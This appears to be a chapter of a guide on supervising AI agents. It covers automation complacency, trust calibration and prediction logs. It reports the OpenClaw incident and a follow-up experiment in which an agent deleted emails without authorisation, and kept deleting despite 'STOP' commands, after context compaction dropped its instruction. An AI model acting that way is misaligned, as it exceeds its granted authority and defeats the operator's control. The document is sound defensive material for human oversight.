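Bainbridge argued that skills deteriorate when people don't use them, and that people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. An operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though they have gone a long time without practice. Many of the people monitoring plants in 1983 had once run them manually and still had those skills. Bainbridge worried that later generations would never acquire them.

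The same could happen to operators whose agents draft their email. An operator who answered clients personally for ten years can tell when a polite draft will annoy one of them, but may be less sure after two years of approving drafts. Someone who had an agent from their first day in business may never have learned to tell.

Attention can fail much sooner than skill. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

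*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested people's attention in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions and corrected most of them, leaving the participants to catch the rest. For some people, the system's reliability stayed the same, and for others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system were substantially worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed.

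An earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes an experiment with this design. At high reliability, the system caught 14 of 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block, and at low reliability it caught nine. People whose system alternated between the two levels soon detected over 80% of the malfunctions it missed. People whose system stayed at one level did much worse, and it made no difference which level it was, so the consistency itself seems to have reduced their attention.

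In the 1993 study, people detected failures very well when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability was steady. This is a good reason for an operator to set aside time to review an agent's work instead of reviewing it while writing something else.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer". As people delegate more, they get less practice at looking for evidence, questioning claims and doing the work themselves, all of which they need to be able to do to supervise. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to skim.

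The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research about students who rely on chatbots and people who write essays with AI, but neither activity is the same as supervising an agent. The code-review studies measured approvals and comments, and Ma and colleagues saw each person for only one session. To measure the loss of skill, a study would have to test the same operators over months to see whether they became worse at finding mistakes.

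Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while keeping track of a long plan. One could also object to their warning on the grounds that some skills are no longer worth keeping. An operator can safely become slow at sorting newsletters, as long as they still know which messages matter.

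### Keeping the ability to check

Researchers have proposed many remedies for complacency and loss of skill, but have tested few of them on people who supervise AI agents.

| Remedy | Who suggests it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regularly do some of the work by hand | Bainbridge; Mitchell and colleagues | In the 1992 report, people who alternated between manual and automatic control every ten minutes showed no lasting loss when they returned to manual control. This says little about months of delegation. |
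| Record your own answer before seeing the agent's | Mitchell and colleagues | Experiments with AI advice suggest that steps like this can reduce overreliance, though people may dislike them. |
| Plant known mistakes and see whether the reviewer finds them | Mitchell and colleagues | Anthropic's test with dangerous commands measured people's attention this way. It didn't test whether planting mistakes improves attention. |
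| Take breaks | Mitchell and colleagues | In the study of app warnings, attention partly recovered after a day without them. |
| Rotate reviewers and recheck long runs of approvals | Yu and colleagues | They propose both without testing them. |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise | Mitchell and colleagues | This is a new proposal, without a test. |

Some of these remedies are for organisations. A person working alone has nobody to rotate with. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers not benefit from the work they approve, but someone who runs their own agent always does.

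Planting mistakes to keep people alert is controversial. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate for this purpose, because people would stop trusting the computer. That is a serious problem if the aim is accurate trust, but it should be manageable if the operator learns afterwards which mistakes were planted and doesn't count them against the agent. Since people can't easily surprise themselves, a simple script could choose five messages that the operator must keep, add them to the agent's list of proposed deletions, and reveal them after the review.

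An operator could combine several of these ideas in one weekly exercise. Before looking at the agent's choices, they take 50 of the week's messages at random and decide which to delete, then compare their answers with the agent's. This gives them practice, a judgement the agent hasn't influenced and a random sample of its work. If the agent is wrong about 5% of the messages and the operator judges all 50 correctly, the comparison has a 92% chance of revealing at least one mistake. At ten seconds a message, the sorting takes just over eight minutes.

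The routine itself is untested. It works best while the agent only marks messages for deletion, because they are all still in the inbox. When the operator and the agent disagree about a message, the operator should reread it before blaming the agent. Some of the mistakes will be the operator's own, and the operator should know that before deciding to take the job back.

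## Measuring and revising your trust

An operator can find out how often the agent is wrong by sorting 50 messages themselves before seeing its choices. To tell whether they had trusted it too much, they also need a written record of how often they expected it to be wrong.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers measure trust mainly by asking people about it or watching what they do. The studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed most often did both. The questionnaires ranged from long validated scales to a single question.

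A questionnaire measures trust on its own scale, so an operator who rates their trust in an agent at 5 out of 7 can't tell whether that is too high for an agent that gets 62% of deletions right. Most studies avoid this problem by comparing groups, and treat people as calibrated if they rate a reliable system higher than an unreliable one. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this measure is only relative, because people could rank the two systems correctly and still overestimate both. Some studies correlate trust with reliability instead, but a person's trust can rise and fall with reliability and still change too much.

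Another 18 papers compared people's behaviour with the best they could have done. In one, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could hand any image to an automated aid. The researchers used the aid's reliability to work out how many images people should delegate, and counted anyone who delegated more as overtrusting. This is good evidence about reliance, but Wischnewski and colleagues note that people may have delegated more simply to reduce their work.

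With both measures, an operator can tell whether they misjudge the agent or knowingly approve work they doubt.

### Two kinds of wrong decision

Someone who reviews an agent's work can accept something faulty or reject something good. It is best to count these separately:

- **Wrong acceptance rate:** faulty items accepted ÷ all faulty items
- **Wrong rejection rate:** good items rejected ÷ all good items

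The wrong acceptance rate is 100% minus the catch rate. Suppose the agent marks 100 messages for deletion, but 38 of them should be kept. One operator approves all 100. A more suspicious operator refuses 76, including all 38 that should be kept. Losing a wanted message costs $5 on average, and keeping an unwanted one costs $0.10.

| | Approves everything | Refuses 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances | 38 of 38 (100%) | 0 of 38 (0%) |
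| Wrong rejections | 0 of 62 (0%) | 38 of 62 (61%) |
| Correct decisions | 62 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Cost of the mistakes | $190.00 | $3.80 |

Both operators are right 62% of the time, but one loses 50 times as much. With client emails, the other operator could lose more, if holding back a good reply for a week loses the sale.

Often accepting bad work suggests overtrust, and often rejecting good work suggests undertrust. If both happen often, the operator can't tell good work from bad, and trusting the agent more or less would only reduce one kind of mistake by increasing the other. In Grunde-McLaughlin's final study, people's mistakes were mostly accepting bad work.

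Wrong rejections are easy to overlook because operators usually discard the work they reject. An operator who rewrites a draft from scratch rarely checks whether the original was good enough. Keeping rejected drafts and rereading a few a week later would give a rough estimate of how many were wrongly rejected.

### How impressions mislead

Operators also judge an agent by whether it seems to help. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested that kind of impression in a randomised trial in early 2025. In the trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip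 then decided whether they could use AI for that task.

The study's participants expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts were even further off, with those in economics predicting savings of 39% and those in machine learning 38%.

The experience did little to change the programmers' minds. One likely reason is that they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said working with AI took less effort, and easier work can feel faster.

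Their forecasts correlated with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They could tell a long task from a short one, but they were wrong about how the AI affected their work.

The slowdown result is now out of date. Even in August 2025, METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than the claim that AI slows developers down. In February, METR (2026) reported a second trial in which AI cut task times by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It believes AI was probably helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

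People's own estimates are still hard to check. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Perhaps knowing about the first trial had made them more accurate, but METR acknowledges that they may have overcorrected or may do different work.

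These studies measured speed and value, but an operator also needs to know whether the work is right. In each case, the operator can write down an estimate beforehand and compare it with a measurement. To test speed, the operator could toss a coin before each of a series of similar jobs to decide whether to use the agent, then time them all, including the time spent correcting the agent. This would reveal only a large difference, since even with 246 tasks, METR's estimate of the slowdown ranged from 2% to 39%.

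### A prediction log

Before each task, the operator records the type of task and what would count as success in a prediction log, and estimates the probability that the agent will succeed. They add the result after checking the work. Because the forecast expresses trust as a probability, the operator can compare it directly with how often the agent succeeds, which they can't do with a trust rating of 5 out of 7.

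Suppose the operator of the small business lets the agent write to colleagues alone, with a ten-minute delay before anything goes out. The agent also sends them calendar invitations in the same way. A success is a message that needed no correction and that the operator had authorised. Here are the first 20 entries, grouped by kind:

| Reply | Forecast | Result | Invitation | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
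| Confirm a report arrived | 98% | Right | Weekly stock call | 98% | Right |
| Say where the holiday form is | 98% | Right | Lunch with Priya | 98% | Right |
| Explain a late delivery | 95% | Right | Budget call with Lisbon | 98% | Wrong hour |
| Answer a parking question | 98% | Right | Interview panel | 95% | Right |
| Pass on a phone number | 98% | Right | Packaging call with Lisbon | 98% | Wrong hour |
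| Thank Marek for his notes | 98% | Right | Delivery planning | 98% | Wrong guest |
| Say who is away on Friday | 98% | Right | Training session | 98% | Right |
| Answer a stock question | 95% | Right | Month-end call with Lisbon | 95% | Wrong hour |
| Confirm an order number | 98% | Right | Fire drill | 98% | Right |
| Turn down an offer of help | 95% | Right | Second budget call with Lisbon | 95% | Wrong hour |

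Overall, the operator expected 97% success and the agent achieved 75%, a gap of 22 points. All the failures were in the invitations, where the agent got only half right and the gap was 47 points. Someone who looked only at the overall gap might also trust the agent less with replies, even though it got all of them right.

This gap is too large to blame on bad luck. If the agent got 97% of invitations right, the chance of five or more failures in ten would be less than one in 100,000. The operator also couldn't tell which invitations were risky, since the forecasts averaged 97% before both successes and failures.

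The gap justifies moving invitations from "act alone" to "act after approval". At $10 a mistake, the operator expected to lose about 30 cents per invitation by letting the agent act alone, less than the 50 cents it costs to ask. At a 50% failure rate, the average loss is $5 per invitation. The calendar software can enforce the change because it handles invitations separately from email.

All four Lisbon calls failed, so the agent probably mishandles time zones. One of the other six invitations failed too, and at that rate the expected loss would still be $1.67. For now, it makes sense to require your approval for all invitations, not only the Lisbon calls.

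The log is only useful if the operator enters every task or picks tasks at random. People remember to log the interesting ones, and those aren't typical. The operator also has to record the forecast before seeing any of the work.

### How much a clean record proves

The ten correct replies are less reassuring than they look, because an agent that got only 80% of replies right would still get ten right in a row about 11% of the time.

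Suppose an agent fails in a share *q* of its tasks. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so

*q* ≈ 3/*n*

After 30 clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%. The table shows what that could mean in money. (The first row uses the exact formula, because 3/*n* is a little too high for small numbers.)

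| Clean runs | Failure rate could be up to | Expected loss at $10 a mistake | Expected loss at $200 a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $2.60 | $52.00 |
| 30 | 10% | $1.00 | $20.00 |
| 60 | 5% | $0.50 | $10.00 |
| 300 | 1% | $0.10 | $2.00 |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | $0.03 | $0.50 |

If *L* is the loss from a mistake and *c* is the cost of asking, a clean record justifies dropping the question once (3/*n*) × *L* is no more than *c*, which means

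*n* ≥ 3*L*/*c*

That is 60 clean runs for emails to colleagues and 1,200 for emails to clients. At ten client emails a week, 1,200 would take more than two years. If the operator could cut the loss from $200 to $20, client emails would need only 120 clean runs.

This standard is strict because it assumes the agent is as unreliable as its record allows. An agent with 30 clean runs is probably better than 90% reliable. An operator with other evidence, such as someone else's results on very similar tasks, could reasonably accept a shorter record. The log of replies isn't enough by itself to justify letting the agent act alone, but it doesn't give the operator a reason to stop either.

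The rule also depends on several assumptions:

- **The tasks are equally hard.** Thirty easy replies are poor evidence about a difficult one.
- **Failures are independent.** Thirty emails from one batch share the same instructions and history, so they may all succeed or fail together.
- **The operator notices every failure.** If they catch only a share *d*, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). With half of the failures caught, 300 apparently clean runs allow a failure rate of 2%.
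- **The count includes the failures.** Starting again after each mistake would make any agent's record look clean. With one failure, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, so one failure in 300 runs allows a rate of 1.6%.
- **The agent and its work stay the same.** A new model version, a new tool, a larger job or a different kind of data can each make the old record irrelevant.

### The inbox that was too big

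The last assumption did not hold in Summer Yue's OpenClaw accident. In an account quoted by Willison, she says she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". She said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost that instruction. Her screenshot shows the agent running deletion commands while she types "Do not do that" at 6:01 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03.

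Yue told another user that she "got overconfident" after weeks of success, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She also said she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and hadn't worked out whether she had missed one. So compaction is her diagnosis, but something else may have contributed.

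If compaction was the cause, even 300 clean sessions in the small inbox would have been evidence of a failure rate of 1% or less only for inboxes too small to trigger compaction.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the incident into an experiment. An agent was given a mailbox, asked to suggest deletions and told not to act until the user said so. Across 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. By the 3/*n* rule, an operator could have concluded that the failure rate was at most 3%. After compaction, a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

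The instruction survived compaction in only 25 sessions. Of the 75 sessions that lost it, 28 ended in unauthorised deletions. In the other 47, an operator would have seen the agent behave well and might have assumed the instruction was still there. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, which is still far too many for an important mailbox.

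The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model well behind today's leaders, so the 30% may not carry over. But *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a related problem with frontier agents. Compaction barely changed their scores on long tasks, but in real coding sessions it dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as instructions about what to build. An operator who logs only whether the job got done could therefore keep recording successes after the agent has lost the instructions that limit it.

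### When an update makes things worse

A better agent can also make an operator's results worse. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* with an online game in which people and an AI assistant called Marvin decided whether objects were defective. Players could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the computer work out the answer, which neither earned nor lost them anything. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its answer earned nothing on average. Players could make money only by learning where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares.

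Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. When the update introduced no new kinds of mistake, players earned more. When it moved the mistakes to different objects, they earned less than players whose Marvin never improved, because they kept accepting answers they had learned to trust. They had to learn which objects Marvin now got wrong before their results recovered.

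Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose an operator has saved 100 messages with known answers. The old version handled 80 correctly, and the new one handles 85.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
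| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 70/80, or 87.5%. An operator who had learned exactly where the old version failed and checked only those 20 messages would have caught every mistake. If they kept checking the same messages after the update, they would catch 5 mistakes and miss 10, even though the agent makes fewer mistakes overall.

Marvin's mistakes followed a simple, visible rule. An agent's rarely do, so operators may have a vaguer idea of where their agent fails, and therefore less to unlearn. But the basic problem also occurs outside the game. When Bansal and colleagues retrained simple prediction models on more data, one that predicted deaths in hospital became more accurate overall but had a compatibility score of only 40%.

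With a saved set of tasks, an operator can check a new version of the agent for new mistakes in an afternoon. The set should include at least one job as large as the largest real one, as well as tasks the old version did well, because the operator has stopped checking those.

### Cues that prompt a second look

An operator can know all this and still fail to notice when conditions change. In Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, people kept relying on the automatic inspection in bad weather even though the screen showed that its reliability had dropped. Other participants received a cue when they chose the automatic inspection at least twice within three checkpoints. The table shows how often people in each group chose to inspect the road themselves.

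| Cue | Good weather | Bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% |
| Text: "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% |
| Cartoon drone with expressive eyes | 20% | 37% |

All four cues changed people's behaviour, and the text cue had the largest effect. Okamura and Yamada suggest that mentioning the choice itself helped, while the other cues only signalled that something was wrong.

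The people who saw the text still left 37% of the bad-weather inspections to the drone, which was right only half the time, while people who inspected the images themselves were right about 86% of the time. Overall accuracy was 72% for people who saw the text and 60% for those who had no cue, but the accuracy differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. A separate measure, how well people and the drone together told potholes from clear road, was significantly better with the text. Each group had only 18 to 29 people, and the results leave out 78 of the 194 recruits because they didn't finish enough inspections in time.

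The experiment covered only overtrust. In another drone study with 70 people, Okamura and Yamada found that a simple cue also helped with undertrust (*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*).

These cues worked because the software had information about when the drone had become unreliable. An operator's software usually lacks that information about an agent, but it can check whether a job falls outside the agent's record. A short script could compare the number of messages in a job with the largest job in the log, or the current model version with the last one tested. If the job is larger or the version is new, the script could pause and display something like "The largest inbox you have tested had 200 messages. This one has 6,000. Switch to suggestions only?" Nobody has tested this cue, and it would have to appear rarely, or the operator would soon click through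 it out of habit.

### Rules for changing a role

It is best to decide in advance what would change the agent's role, because an operator who has just lost a client's email, or just saved an afternoon, is in a poor position to judge.

| What happened | What to do with the role | What to do with the record |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3*L*/*c* clean runs | Widen it by one step, for that kind of task only | Keep counting |
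| A near miss: the agent got it wrong, but a delay or a check stopped the harm | Don't widen it, and check every such task until you know the cause | Count it as a failure |
| A failure with small, reversible harm | Narrow it if the expected loss now exceeds the cost of asking | Count it as a failure |
| Serious harm, or any unauthorised action | Remove the permission at once | Start a new count only after changing something |
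| A new model version or tool, or a larger or different job | Go back one step until the agent passes the saved tasks | Start a new count and keep the old one for comparison |

A near miss counts as a failure because the log measures the agent's work, and the agent made the same mistake it would have made without the safeguard. An operator who catches a wrong price during the ten-minute delay learns that the delay is useful, but also that the agent gets prices wrong.

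Unauthorised actions get stricter treatment than poor work, even when they do no harm. An agent that has ignored a limit once may do so again when more is at stake, and the operator can't estimate that risk from the harmless case. OpenClaw apologised to Yue, told her, "It won't happen again," and recorded a hard rule that it must get approval before acting, but she had already given it a similar instruction before the incident.

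An operator who starts a new count after a failure is just discarding bad results unless they have changed something that could have caused the failure and the new runs include the situation in which it happened.

A narrower role should still produce evidence. If the agent prepares invitations for approval instead of losing the job altogether, each invitation adds an entry to the log.

After most updates, rerunning the saved tasks and briefly returning the agent to a more cautious role should be enough. The operator should go back further if the agent makes new mistakes on those tasks, or if the update adds a tool that lets it do something it couldn't do before. Returning to the most cautious role after every update would be too strict, because some agents get a new version every few weeks and would never finish their probation.

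For the invitations, the operator could add a rule that the agent must state the time in both cities, then rerun the four Lisbon calls on a test calendar. Even if all four come out right, the count of clean runs starts at zero, because the operator wrote the rule with those cases in mind. At five invitations a week, 60 clean runs would take 12 weeks, and approving them would cost about $30 of the operator's time. If half of the invitations were still wrong despite the rule, letting the agent send those 60 without approval would cost about $300.
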